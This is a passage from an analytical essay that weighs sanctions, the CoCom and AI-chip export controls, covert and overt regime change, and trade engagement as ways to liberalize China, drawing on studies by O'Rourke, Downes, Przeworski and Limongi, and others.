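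The sanctions did help to largely disarm Iraq, even though they did not make it freer. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear program. UN inspections and American bombing were partly responsible, but the embargo had also kept Saddam short of money and parts.

Iran is the best-studied recent case. *Cognitive Warfare, Hybrid Pressure, and Sovereign Resilience* (2026) collects estimates of the damage sanctions did there. Laudati and Pesaran put the loss at 1 to 2 percentage points of growth a year, which over thirty years would leave an economy about 26 to 45 percent smaller than it could have been. Farzanegan and Habibi estimated what would have happened without sanctions using a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that matches Iran's path before the sanctions. By 2019, Iran's middle class was 28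 percent smaller than this comparison predicted. *Confrontation with the West and Long-Run Economic and Institutional Outcomes* (2026) uses similar methods and also finds a lasting economic shortfall. Some of the measured damage may come from domestic mismanagement rather than foreign pressure, but the damage was clearly large.

The political results were mixed. Hufbauer thinks economic misery helped elect Hassan Rouhani, a relative moderate, as president in 2013. Two years later Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief, so pressure with clear terms for relief did change its foreign conduct. But the supreme leader stayed in power, and the deal collapsed after Trump abandoned it in 2018. Farzanegan and Gutmann found that a surprise tightening of sanctions raises the risk of riots and terrorism in Iran but lowers the risk of civil war. Sanctions also shrank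 the middle class, which people often hope will bring about peaceful reform.

Venezuela suggests much the same. *Sanctions and Venezuelan Migration* (2024) found that sanctions contributed significantly to the country's economic collapse, but found no evidence that they had swayed President Nicolás Maduro's government. American forces seized Maduro in January 2026, and his vice president took over.

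### CoCom and Soviet computers

Technology controls have a different purpose from ordinary sanctions. Pape distinguishes economic sanctions, which impose pain to make the target change its policy, from a strategic embargo, which withholds particular goods to slow an adversary's military progress. A strategic embargo makes no demands, so it can succeed even if the adversary's government never changes its policy.

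The main precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which the United States and its allies set up in 1949. It eventually included Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Members kept common lists of restricted arms, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses. A company that wanted to sell a sensitive computer to the Soviet Union had to apply to its own government, which had to ask the committee for an exception. Any member could veto the request.

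CoCom had no treaty and no enforcement body, so it depended on each government's willingness to enforce the rules. Western Europeans wanted to trade with the East and got the lists of controlled goods cut sharply in 1954. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied a Soviet shipyard with machinery for making quieter submarine propellers. Soviet agents also bought or stole Western computers and chips throughout the Cold War.

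The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing partly because of its own decisions. In the late 1960s, its planners chose to copy IBM's System/360 instead of developing their own designs. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, about seven years after IBM began delivering the originals. The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying kept Soviet industry permanently behind, because the Americans had moved on by the time a Soviet factory mastered a stolen design. Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable parts in quantity, even when they had the designs.

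East Germany spent heavily on making its own chips. It presented its first one-megabit memory chip in 1988, about two years after Japanese companies had begun mass production, and never made many. This supports the view that embargoes slow a country's technological progress, but nobody has worked out how much of the lag came from CoCom's export controls and how much from central planning.

CoCom's political effect is even harder to find. Some Soviet leaders wanted an opening to the West in the 1980s partly because they worried about microelectronics, so CoCom may have contributed to Moscow's retreat. But by 1985 it had restricted Soviet access to technology for 35 years while Soviet leaders kept the political system closed. The technology lag began to matter politically when a leader who already wanted reform came to power.

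### What the chip controls restrict

The American controls on AI chips are a strategic embargo of this kind. The Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. They apply to chips that American companies design and to many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so Washington can control what factories in Taiwan make for Chinese customers.

The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's A100, the company's leading chip when it came out in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores 148 × 16 = 2,368.

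The 2022 ban covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling chips in China with slower connections but the same computing power. Washington closed that loophole a year later, and in December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

Other controls cover the machines that make chips. The most important are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it has never been allowed to sell them to China. Japan and the Netherlands joined some of the American restrictions on older machines in 2023.

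Enforcement of American chip controls has been leaky, and the policy has been inconsistent. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, a kind of access Washington moved against in November 2026. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip far above the old threshold, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

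### Do the controls bind, or do they speed up substitution?

The evidence that the controls limit China starts with the roughly sevenfold American advantage in compute. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese labs say the chip shortage is one of their main constraints, and one called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic has a stake in tighter controls, but the executives had little reason to make American policy look effective. Chinese factories lack EUV machines and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic cites a projection that Huawei's output of computing power will fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027.

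Critics argue that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. Before 2022, a Chinese lab that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to put up with Huawei's slower chips and less mature software. Afterward, it had to help Huawei improve them. Scarcity also pushes labs to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained the model that startled American investors in early 2025 on about 2,000 of Nvidia's reduced-performance chips, at a small fraction of the usual cost for the final training run. In December 2025, Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet made a working chip.

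Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on its own chips years before the controls, and that finding more efficient methods takes compute. The reply about spending is only partly convincing. Subsidies can build factories, but they don't make customers choose inferior Chinese chips, as the controls did.

Both sides can be right about Huawei, because its output can grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia's. If Huawei's output rises by half in a year while Nvidia's triples, Huawei's output drops from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. So far, substitution has not closed the gap in compute. It could still do so if Chinese factories overcome the EUV problem, in which case the controls would have helped create an industry that no longer needs the restricted technology.

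The effect on AI models is much less clear. After four years of controls, the best Chinese models were still only months behind. Without the controls they might have been level or ahead, but nobody can observe what Chinese labs would have built with unlimited chips. The shortage probably hurts a lab more when it serves millions of users or runs thousands of experiments than when it trains a single model for a benchmark.

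None of this has visibly weakened the Party's control. The official aim of the controls is to slow China's military and its AI, so by that standard they have not failed. People who expect the controls to weaken the Party as well need a reason to think that a slower AI industry would split it or turn the public against it, and neither CoCom nor the record of sanctions provides one. An example of a strong single-party state opening its politics because it could not get a particular technology, without a war, a coup or a leader who already wanted reform, would be good evidence for their view. If the November 2026 rule widens the gap in AI models for several years and Chinese politics stays closed, that would be evidence against it.

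## What became of countries whose regimes were changed from outside

Sanctions leave a government to decide whether to give way. A foreign power with superior AI might try to take that decision away by killing the rulers, strengthening their opponents or turning their security forces against them. Amodei's proposal for AI-aided intelligence work inside autocracies points in this direction. This is the most active form of the hope, and it fails if outsiders cannot overthrow a strong government or if the one they install is no better. Either finding would strengthen the case for coexistence, though the bargain and the strategy of exhaustion could still work.

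### Sixty-four secret attempts

The fullest record of such attempts is O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018), which uses declassified files to list 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts to replace a foreign government during the Cold War, between 1947 and 1989. She counts an attempt as a success if the people Washington backed came to power during it. By that standard, 25 of the covert attempts (39 percent) and 4 of the overt ones succeeded.

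An operation could count as a success even if the new government was no freer than the old one. Washington backed authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 covert cases, and at least six times it tried to replace a liberal democracy with a dictatorship. The success rate therefore shows how often a superpower could get its own candidates into office, which is only the first step toward a freer country.

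The rate varied widely by method. Some operations used more than one, so the attempts below add up to more than 64.

| Covert method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a party win elections | 16 | 12 |
| Sponsoring a military coup | 13 | 9 |
| Promoting a democratic revolution | 8 | 4 |
| Aiding dissidents, usually armed | 35 | 4 |
| Assassination | 3 | 0 |

The methods at the top of the table are hard to use against China, which has no competitive national elections to influence. Even where Washington did influence elections, as in France, Italy and Japan, its favorites were often already ahead. None of the American-backed coups was aimed at a single-party regime, and O'Rourke notes that well-organized regimes of this kind tend to have better relations with their armies. Democratic revolutions succeeded half the time, but they needed a strong movement already in place. Poland's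 Solidarity had more than nine million members before covert American aid reached it.

Aid to dissidents usually failed. The data include two cases from China. From 1949 to 1968 the United States helped Muslim clans in the northwest, nationalist guerrillas based in Burma and other opponents of Mao Zedong, and from 1958 it also backed Tibetan fighters. None of these groups came close to taking power. Covert operations succeeded 10 percent of the time against Soviet allies, compared with 70 percent against American allies.

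O'Rourke attributes much of this to a trade-off between size and secrecy. A CIA officer who worked on operations against the Soviet Union and China estimated that a resistance cell of ten people had a 50 percent chance of containing an informer or otherwise being known to the police. If every recruit adds the same risk, a network of fifty would escape detection only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). A movement large enough to threaten a police state was therefore almost certain to be discovered.

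### Why installed governments disappoint

O'Rourke also followed the target countries for at least ten years and compared how often they and the United States threatened or used force against each other. The chance of this in any ten years was about 5 percent for countries that Washington had left alone, 6 percent after a successful covert operation and 50 percent after a failed one. If attempts succeeded at the same rate as those against Soviet allies, the chance of a military confrontation after an attempt would be 45 percent.

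Washington did not choose its targets at random and may have been heading for a confrontation with many of them anyway, so O'Rourke compared each target with two similar countries where the United States had not intervened. Failed attempts still made military disputes, civil wars and mass killings by the state more likely. Successful ones had no clear effect on any of the three. Covert operations as a whole had no consistent effect on democracy. The comparison can only account for measured differences, but it gives no support to the idea that a failed secret attempt is harmless.

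More surprisingly, successful operations brought no improvement. O'Rourke argues that a weak government that defies a superpower usually has a strong reason to, such as a dangerous neighbor or a public that would not forgive a concession, and that the next government inherits that reason. Leaders who kept doing what Washington wanted were mostly those who depended on its aid, and their dependence gave their opponents a cause. About half of the governments that came to power through these operations later fell to a coup, a revolution, a war or an assassination.

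Downes (2021), in *Catastrophic Success*, found much the same in two centuries of regime changes around the world. Regime change raised the risk of civil war and of a violent end for the new leader, and did not make conflict between the intervening country and the target less likely. In *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an earlier essay excerpted by the history site Bunk, he wrote that more than 40 percent of the target countries had a civil war within ten years.

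Downes gives two explanations, according to a review of his book in Responsible Statecraft (2021). One is military disintegration. An invader that defeats an army can also break it up, leaving thousands of trained men without pay but with access to weapons, and some of them start an insurgency. The other is the problem of competing principals. An installed ruler acts on behalf of two principals, the foreign patron and the public at home. If they want different things, obeying the patron risks a revolt, while obeying the public may lead the patron to cut off aid or find another ruler. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, Downes found the greatest danger where outsiders replaced only the leader, especially if the army also fell apart.

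Holding elections does not solve the problem by itself. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes (2013) studied 70 regime changes in the twentieth century and found that pro-democratic reforms seldom took hold unless the country was already suited to them. Wealth, social homogeneity and past experience of representative government helped. In a Belfer Center brief, they point out that poor, weak states are the easiest to overthrow and the least likely to become democracies afterward.

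### Japan and Germany, Iran, Iraq

Japan and West Germany had most of the right conditions in 1945. Both were industrial countries with fairly homogeneous populations. Germany had been a democracy from 1919 to 1933, and political parties had led most Japanese governments between 1918 and 1932. The victors also stayed for years, wrote or supervised new constitutions, and paid for much of the recovery.

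The victors disbanded the German and Japanese armies, which according to Downes's first explanation should have led to insurgencies. In Germany the Allies held millions of soldiers prisoner and had enormous forces on the ground. In Japan about 350,000 American troops occupied a country of more than 70 million, or roughly five for every thousand people, a slightly lower ratio than in Iraq in 2003. But the emperor had told his soldiers to stop fighting, and the Japanese state still functioned well enough to carry out the surrender and send them home.

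Leaders in West Germany and Japan also faced less conflict between what Washington wanted and what their own citizens wanted, because many Germans and Japanese feared the Soviet Union and wanted American protection. Konrad Adenauer in West Germany and Shigeru Yoshida in Japan could ally with Washington and still win elections, which few later rulers with American backing have been able to do.

In Iran, American and British intelligence organized the coup of August 1953 against Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister who had nationalized the British-owned oil industry. The coup strengthened the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, a reliable American ally for the next 25 years, and O'Rourke counts it as a success. But in 1964 the shah's government exempted American military personnel from Iranian courts, and when the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini denounced the law, the shah sent him into exile. Khomeini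 returned in 1979 to lead a revolution, and the government it established has been hostile to the United States ever since. The shah's own repression was a major cause of the revolution, so it cannot be blamed entirely on the coup.

An Iraqi government later faced nearly the same choice and made the opposite decision. In 2011 the United States wanted legal immunity for any American troops who stayed in Iraq, but Iraqi politicians would not grant it, and the troops left. Iraqis also elected several parties with close ties to Iran, although President George W. Bush had expected them, once free, to choose leaders who shared American values.

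Baghdad fell within three weeks of the invasion in 2003. In May the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and sent several hundred thousand men home, some of whom joined the insurgency. Fighting between Sunni and Shia Muslims peaked in 2006 and 2007 and killed tens of thousands. Former army officers later helped lead the Islamic State, which captured Iraq's second-largest city in 2014. Iraq has held competitive elections since 2005, a real change from Saddam Hussein's rule, but Freedom House still rates it not free.

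### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

The United States attacked two hostile governments in the first two months of 2026. In January its forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face criminal charges. No American died in the operation, according to ACLED's *Iran may be a turning point for US regime change objectives*. Middle East Forum's *U.S. Plans for Venezuela's Transition Offers a Cautionary Tale for Iran* cites reports that Washington then supported a handover to Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, to keep order and avoid sending tens of thousands of troops.

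Rodríguez has since repaired relations with the United States and made reforms that suit it. In October she promised elections under a "revamped" electoral authority and ordered a review of state property that could be privatized or returned to its former owners (Xinhua, *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections*, 2026). She gave no date, and told Venezuelans that only someone who knew the state from the inside could lead the process (MercoPress, *I am the right person*, 2026). When asked in November whether she would run, she said she didn't know (Mann, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026). In early December she was still acting president and the elections had no date (The Rio Times, *Venezuela's Acting President Urges Calm*, 2026).

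Venezuela has a new leader and a new foreign policy, but the leader comes from the old government and was not elected. Most foreign policy analysts use "regime change" only for efforts to transform a country's system of rule, not its personnel (Fortune, 2026). By that definition, regime change has not happened in Venezuela yet. Leaving the state and the army in place may be why the country avoided Iraq's fate, but it also lets Maduro's colleagues decide when to risk losing power.

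Iran looked at least as vulnerable. The SAIS Observer's *Levers of Power* (2026) reports that the currency had collapsed and that the government had killed thousands to put down protests in more than two hundred cities, the largest wave since 1979. On February 28, American and Israeli strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, and the defense minister. President Trump told Iranians to take control of their future.

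The Islamic Republic's system of government survived, though it has different leaders and may have become more of a military regime. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him and by June had issued a dozen written messages in his father's confrontational style without appearing in public, according to Space War's AFP report *Mojtaba Khamenei*. It is unclear how much power he has. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making decisions together, and Goat's *Who is in charge of Iran?* (2026) described factions trying to exploit the new leader's absence. By August, former intelligence officials from Iran and Israel thought the Revolutionary Guards might dominate the most important decisions, according to Perry's *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (2026).

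American officials disagreed about the purpose of the war with Iran. Phenomenal World's *The Venezuela Illusion* (2026) notes that Trump promised to topple the Islamic Republic, while his secretary of state called the attack preemptive and his Pentagon chief wanted to destroy Iran's nuclear program, missiles and navy. By the narrower aims, the war might count as a partial success. But it weakens the case that a regime will fall once its leaders are dead and its people are angry. The Iranian government had crushed the protests before the bombing began, and its surviving commanders still had men willing to shoot.

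### Panama, Grenada and better planning

Defenders of regime change can point to quick and lasting successes. American troops invaded Grenada in 1983, after a faction of its Marxist government had murdered the prime minister, and Panama in 1989, to remove the dictator Manuel Noriega. Both countries soon held free elections, and Freedom House rates both as free today. In Panama the Americans could install a president who had already been elected, Guillermo Endara, whose victory seven months earlier Noriega had annulled.

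These cases prove that the policy can work, but the conditions were very favorable. Grenada had about 100,000 people. Panama had fewer than three million, and thousands of American soldiers were already based there. O'Rourke calculates that in its covert operations in the Western Hemisphere, the United States had a military that was on average 217 times as large as the target's.

Supporters also argue that removing a tyrant can do much good even if democracy is slow to follow. Foreign Affairs' *How to Topple Maduro* (2025) predicted less migration and drug trafficking, more freedom and prosperity, and an end to Venezuela's cooperation with China, Cuba, Iran and Russia. Rodríguez's turn toward Washington is consistent with the last prediction, but the predicted freedom depends on an election she has not scheduled.

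A believer in AI could go further and argue that past attempts failed because planners knew too little. American planners often did not know who would fight, which exiles were exaggerating their support or what would happen after the regime fell. AI that could read every intercepted message and test thousands of plans might do much better. O'Rourke gives this argument some support in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of her book with her reply. Her reasons for failure include poor intelligence, foreign allies' inflated claims about their popularity and a habit of underestimating Soviet power.

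AI might also weaken the trade-off between size and secrecy. The police would have far fewer chances to plant an informer among ten people running ten thousand software agents than among ten thousand recruits. This is probably the best reason to think the Cold War figures understate what a state with a large AI lead could do.

But ignorance was only part of the trouble. Governments sometimes ignored good advice, and better advice wouldn't help if they ignored that too. President Obama armed Syrian rebels even though he doubted that covert regime change worked and intelligence analysts had briefed him on its low success rate. Before the Iraq war, American officials warned against several of the mistakes that were later made there.

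Even under a perfect plan, the new ruler would have to answer to both the foreign power and the public. AI could predict that Iraqis would elect parties friendly to Iran, but the prediction would not change what they wanted. It might find a candidate acceptable to both Washington and the public where one existed, as in countries such as postwar Japan. If no such candidate existed, a good adviser would recommend against trying to change the regime.

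The target would also have AI, even if it was behind, and in a country full of cameras and monitored phones, finding conspirators may be easier than hiding them. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, one of O'Rourke's reviewers, suspects that new technology will lead to more attempts but less influence, because governments will try interference when it becomes easier, even if they aren't committed enough to see it through, and against societies that have become harder to manipulate. He was writing in 2021 about election meddling and cyber operations, not AI that can plan a campaign by itself.

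### A large state with nuclear weapons

No foreign power has ever overthrown the government of a nuclear-armed state. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads, which rules out an occupation like those that produced democratic Japan and Germany and makes a strike like the one on Khamenei extraordinarily dangerous. An operation against Beijing would have to be covert, at least at first, so the relevant figures are those for covert attempts against strong single-party states, which are about the worst in the data. These figures may be too optimistic, since most of the countries the United States targeted were far weaker than China.

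A broken army would also be more dangerous in China than it was in Iraq, where former soldiers took rifles and explosives with them. If the Chinese army split, rival commanders might hold nuclear weapons, and neither the United States nor anyone else could send enough troops to secure them.

The problem of competing principals would be different in China, because a new ruler would govern 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest economy and would not need American aid to survive. He would be less likely than the shah to look like a puppet, but also less likely to do as Washington wished. If O'Rourke is right that a country's interests outlast its leaders, the new ruler would still want influence over Taiwan and the South China Sea.

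China looks more promising on the conditions that Monten and Downes found to favor democracy. It is much richer than most countries where outsiders have changed the regime, and its population is fairly homogeneous. But it has little experience with democracy. The mainland's one serious attempt at a national parliament, elected in 1912 and 1913, ended within a year when the president suppressed it. So a supporter of regime change could reasonably say that democracy would have a better chance in China than in Iraq, if the regime could be changed without a war.

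Venezuela is an early test of whether removing a leader can open up a political system. The answer will be fairly clear if Rodríguez holds an election that her side could lose and then accepts the result. Evidence that this could work in China would have to be stronger. It would require an AI-aided operation that brought down a well-organized single-party state not already threatened by a mass movement, and left a freer government in control of its army.

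## Why trade and contact did not liberalize China

For about twenty-five years after the Cold War, the United States traded with China and engaged with its government, partly in the hope that contact would weaken the Communist Party's control. It did not, and people who want a lasting AI lead often cite this failure as a reason to shut China out. To expect exclusion to change the regime, they must assume that engagement failed because it was too soft, while Campbell and Sullivan's case for coexistence requires only that outsiders have little influence whether they engage with China or exclude it.

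### The bet on trade

In March 2000 the White House asked Congress to give China permanent normal trade relations, which would end the yearly review of whether Chinese goods could enter at ordinary tariffs. China was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). After discussing American exports, Clinton (2000) argued in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* that trade would change Chinese politics. He said the Party had long controlled people as their employer, landlord and shopkeeper, and would lose those means of control as competition closed state factories and workers moved to private companies. People who got ahead in business would "demand a greater say". Cheap phones and internet connections would spread ideas, and he joked that cracking down on the internet was like "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall".

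Clinton said WTO membership would not create a free society overnight and that China would choose its own path. But he thought trade would make China's leaders face the choice of political reform sooner, and that Congress would help the hard-liners if it voted no. Martin Lee, who led Hong Kong's Democratic Party, supported the agreement, as did Ren Wanding, a dissident whom the Communist Party had repeatedly imprisoned.

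Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, predicted in 1996 that China would become a democracy around 2015. In a version of this argument written for the Hoover Institution, he said that "Washington bets that a rich China will become democratic". He expected China's income per head to reach $7,000 by about 2015, and Taiwan and South Korea had both become democracies as they grew rich. He was also encouraged by village elections, which had chosen 90 percent of China's village committees by the early 1990s. Taiwan's move to democracy had also begun with local elections.

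Rowen forecast something more modest than full democracy. He explained in *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (2001) that he expected Freedom House to rate China at least "Partly Free". He noted that in 1998 it had given that rating or better to all 31 countries with incomes above $7,500 per person. After recalculating China's income, he moved the date from 2015 to 2020. He returned to 2015 in *When will the Chinese people be free?* (2007) and added that China would be fully "Free" by 2025.

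### Does wealth bring down dictatorships?

Clinton and Rowen both relied on modernization theory, which political scientists usually trace to a 1959 article by Seymour Martin Lipset. In this theory, economic development makes a society too complicated to run by command. People move to cities, get an education and form their own organizations. Employers need workers' cooperation, and workers know things that officials don't. Eventually the middle class, the workers or both push the dictatorship out.

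Rich countries are mostly democracies, and Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, gave two possible explanations. Growth might bring dictatorships down, as the theory predicts. Or dictatorships might fall for many reasons, such as a lost war or the death of a ruler, and the democracies that replace them might last only in rich countries. To find out which was right, they followed 224 regimes in 135 countries from 1950 to 1990, measuring incomes in 1985 dollars.

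They found that wealth does protect democracies. A democracy with an income below $1,000 a head had a 12.5 percent chance of collapsing in any given year, so it could expect to last about eight years. No democracy collapsed at an income above $6,055, the level of Argentina in 1975. (Thailand has since been an exception, when its army seized power in 2006.)

The evidence that wealth creates democracies was much weaker. A dictatorship's yearly chance of becoming a democracy rose from under 1 percent in the poorest countries to about 6 percent at incomes between $5,000 and $7,000, then dropped to about 3 percent above that. The last figure comes from a single transition, so the drop may not be real. But only 19 dictatorships had developed long enough to test the theory properly. Some, like Singapore's, did not fall, and the others fell at very different incomes.

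Democracies last longer in rich countries, which is enough to explain most of the link between wealth and democracy. Suppose every dictatorship has a 2 percent chance of becoming a democracy each year, whatever the country's income. In poor countries, where democracies collapse at a rate of 12.5 percent a year, about 14 percent of regimes will be democracies in the long run (2/(2 + 12.5)). In rich countries, where they collapse at a rate of 0.2 percent a year, about 91 percent will be (2/(2 + 0.2)). Nearly all rich countries would then be democracies, even though wealth did not make dictatorships more likely to fall.

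Przeworski and Limongi apply the same reasoning to Taiwan. If its dictatorship had a 2 percent chance of falling each year from 1961, it would have had about an even chance of falling by 1995, even without economic growth. They think Taiwan most likely democratized for geopolitical reasons. If so, Rowen's favorite precedent is weak evidence of what growth would do in China. Rowen also supported his forecast with Przeworski's finding that rich democracies last, but that finding doesn't help predict when a rich dictatorship will end.

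Other political scientists have since found that growth does make a transition to democracy more likely. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, in *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, argue instead that events at turning points in history put some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy, and others on a path to neither. The dispute is unresolved, but in 2000 the theory was already an unreliable basis for predicting what a particular government would do.

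### China's record since 1990

China did grow richer, as supporters of trade had expected. The table below shows World Bank estimates of China's income per person, in 2017 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, alongside Freedom House's ratings, which run from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free).

| Year | Income per head | Political rights | Civil liberties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | about $1,400 | 7 | 7 |
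| 2000 | about $3,500 | 7 | 6 |
| 2010 | about $8,900 | 7 | 6 |
| 2020 | about $16,300 | 7 | 6 |
| 2024 | about $20,000 | 7 | 6 |

In 2001 Rowen assumed that China's income per head would grow by 4.5 percent a year until 2020, and it grew faster, by about 8 percent. Yet the only improvement in either Freedom House rating came in 1998, before China joined the WTO. On Freedom House's finer 100-point scale, China fell from 17 in the 2015 report to 9 in the 2025 report, during the decade when Rowen expected it to open up.

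The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, gets a similar result by another method. According to its *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*, it asks several experts on each country to judge dozens of features of its politics, such as media censorship, and combines their answers into scores from 0 to 1. China's score for liberal democracy has stayed below 0.1 since 1990. V-Dem's 2026 report still classifies China as an autocracy, according to Democracy Without Borders.

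These measures mostly cover politics and leave out much of what changed in private life. In *Can China become a democracy?* (Seminar, 2007), the political scientist Larry Diamond wrote that China was much more open and pluralistic than it had been for most of the 1980s. People could choose their jobs, move around the country and live more or less as they liked, provided they didn't challenge the Party.

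### Was democracy the aim?

Campbell and Ely Ratner, another former Obama administration official, wrote in *The China Reckoning* (2018) that American policymakers had wrongly expected diplomacy and trade to bring political and economic openness to China.

Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist who had advised Vice President Dick Cheney, agrees that the supporters of engagement were wrong. But in an interview with Barboza (2022), *Aaron Friedberg on What the U.S. Got Wrong About China*, he called engagement a gamble rather than a blunder. He thinks the mistake was to keep raising the stakes while ignoring signs that the gamble was failing. In his view, Americans had misunderstood the Chinese Communist Party, a Leninist party whose most basic principle is that it must have a monopoly of power. He knows of only one party organized on Leninist lines that gave up power willingly, Taiwan's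 Kuomintang. The journalist James Mann had warned much earlier that engagement might fail. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) quotes him asking what would happen if China became rich and fully integrated into the world economy but remained "entirely undemocratic".

Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, replies that critics have exaggerated what officials expected. By his account, the Clinton administration thought trade would make Chinese society more liberal, but was much less sure about the government. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told senators in 1997 that progress on political rights was "by no means inevitable". That year Clinton listed six areas in which he hoped to draw China into international arrangements, including trade, arms control and the environment. Johnston thinks China became more cooperative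 in all of them except human rights.

Neil Thomas reached a similar conclusion in MacroPolo's *Matters of Record* (2019). He read Clinton's seven national security strategies and found calls for progress on human rights but no mention of democratizing China. The famous speech of March 2000 was the last of Clinton's four major speeches on China, and Thomas suspects that Clinton made it more stirring than the others to win over a skeptical Congress. Thomas also credits engagement with getting China to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, tighten its controls on exports of military technology and support efforts to freeze North Korea's nuclear program.

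Johnston and Thomas are persuasive about the government's priorities, but less so about what its leaders believed. Johnston quotes Clinton as saying in early 1997 that the growth of liberty in China was "inevitable". Thomas quotes the first President Bush, who wrote in 1998 that commercial incentives make the move to democracy "inexorable". American leaders seem to have expected political change without making it the main purpose of their policy, so they could get much of what they wanted from China even though they were badly wrong about its future.

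Johnston adds that Washington put little pressure on Beijing over human rights, especially after Clinton gave up an early attempt to link them to trade. A supporter of tougher methods could conclude that nobody has really tried combining trade with sustained pressure. Friedberg, a leading critic of engagement, agrees that the United States had a lot of leverage it didn't use, but he doubts that using it would have changed the regime.

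### How the Party kept its monopoly

Under modernization theory, business owners were likely opponents of the regime, but the Party made many of them its allies. In 2001 its leader, Jiang Zemin, invited private entrepreneurs to join. Diamond observed that many officials had also become rich capitalists. A business owner who depended on officials for loans, land and licenses had little to gain from angering them, and might not want to give workers more power either. Owners who became too independent got into trouble. Chen Yun, a senior leader under Deng Xiaoping, had compared the market to a bird in a cage. The Party could loosen its control over the market when it wanted growth and tighten it when it felt threatened.

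Clinton was right that the internet would spread. China had 9 million internet addresses when he spoke and now has more than a billion users. But the government blocked many foreign sites and made Chinese companies responsible for what people posted on their sites, so the companies had to hire censors. For a time it also tolerated some online criticism, activist lawyers and independent charities. Western observers saw this as the start of liberalization. Friedberg thinks the Party was letting people vent their frustration and learning what made them unhappy, and that it stopped tolerating this when it began to look dangerous.

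The Party also rebuilt its organization. It set up branches inside private companies to follow workers who left the state sector. It never let competitive elections spread from the villages to the provinces or the national government, as they had spread upward in Taiwan. After Xi Jinping took over in 2012, he disciplined huge numbers of officials for corruption, including some of his rivals, and in 2018 he ended the two-term limit on the presidency. The police detained or questioned about 300 lawyers and activists in a campaign that began in July 2015. In Xinjiang the authorities interned Uyghurs and other Muslims on a vast scale.

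Trade gave citizens phones and private jobs, but the growth it brought also paid for much of the government's police, cameras and censors. Clinton had considered which forms of control the Party would lose, but not that it could afford new ones.

### Why opening an economy can increase repression

Opening the economy has also failed to liberalize autocracies other than China. The political scientist José Kaire has found that about half of all autocracies became more repressive after they opened their economies. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) argues that free markets threaten party officials, generals and other insiders by creating rich outsiders who may later demand a share of power. If the insiders are strong enough to stage a coup, the dictator has to compensate them, and one way is to crack down on the opposition. When Mexico's presidents opened the economy, for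 example, they repressed opponents whom they had previously tolerated.

The theory also implies that a dictator with weak insiders can open the economy without this extra repression. Kaire (2019), in *Compensating Autocratic Elites*, found statistical support for this distinction across many autocracies. George Washington University's *Opening Up by Cracking Down* (2022) describes how some elected governments in developing countries also used repression, jailing union leaders and banning strikes to push through free trade.

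China fits Kaire's theory only partly. In 1989 Deng had to keep the support of powerful Party elders, some of whom thought reform had gone too far, and the massacre that June could have reassured them. But repression increased again under Xi, who had weakened the other leaders and was not opening the economy much, so something besides appeasing insiders must explain the increase.

Kaire thinks AI could strengthen Xi further. Xi has put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees science and technology, and the state favors AI companies that follow his priorities. If the founders of these companies owe their success to him, they could become a new base of support and make him less dependent on the old elite. Supporters of technology denial could argue that a smaller AI industry would give Xi fewer such allies. But a chip shortage might help him in another way, because companies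 that can't buy enough chips abroad will depend more on whoever allocates them at home.

### Would exclusion have done better?

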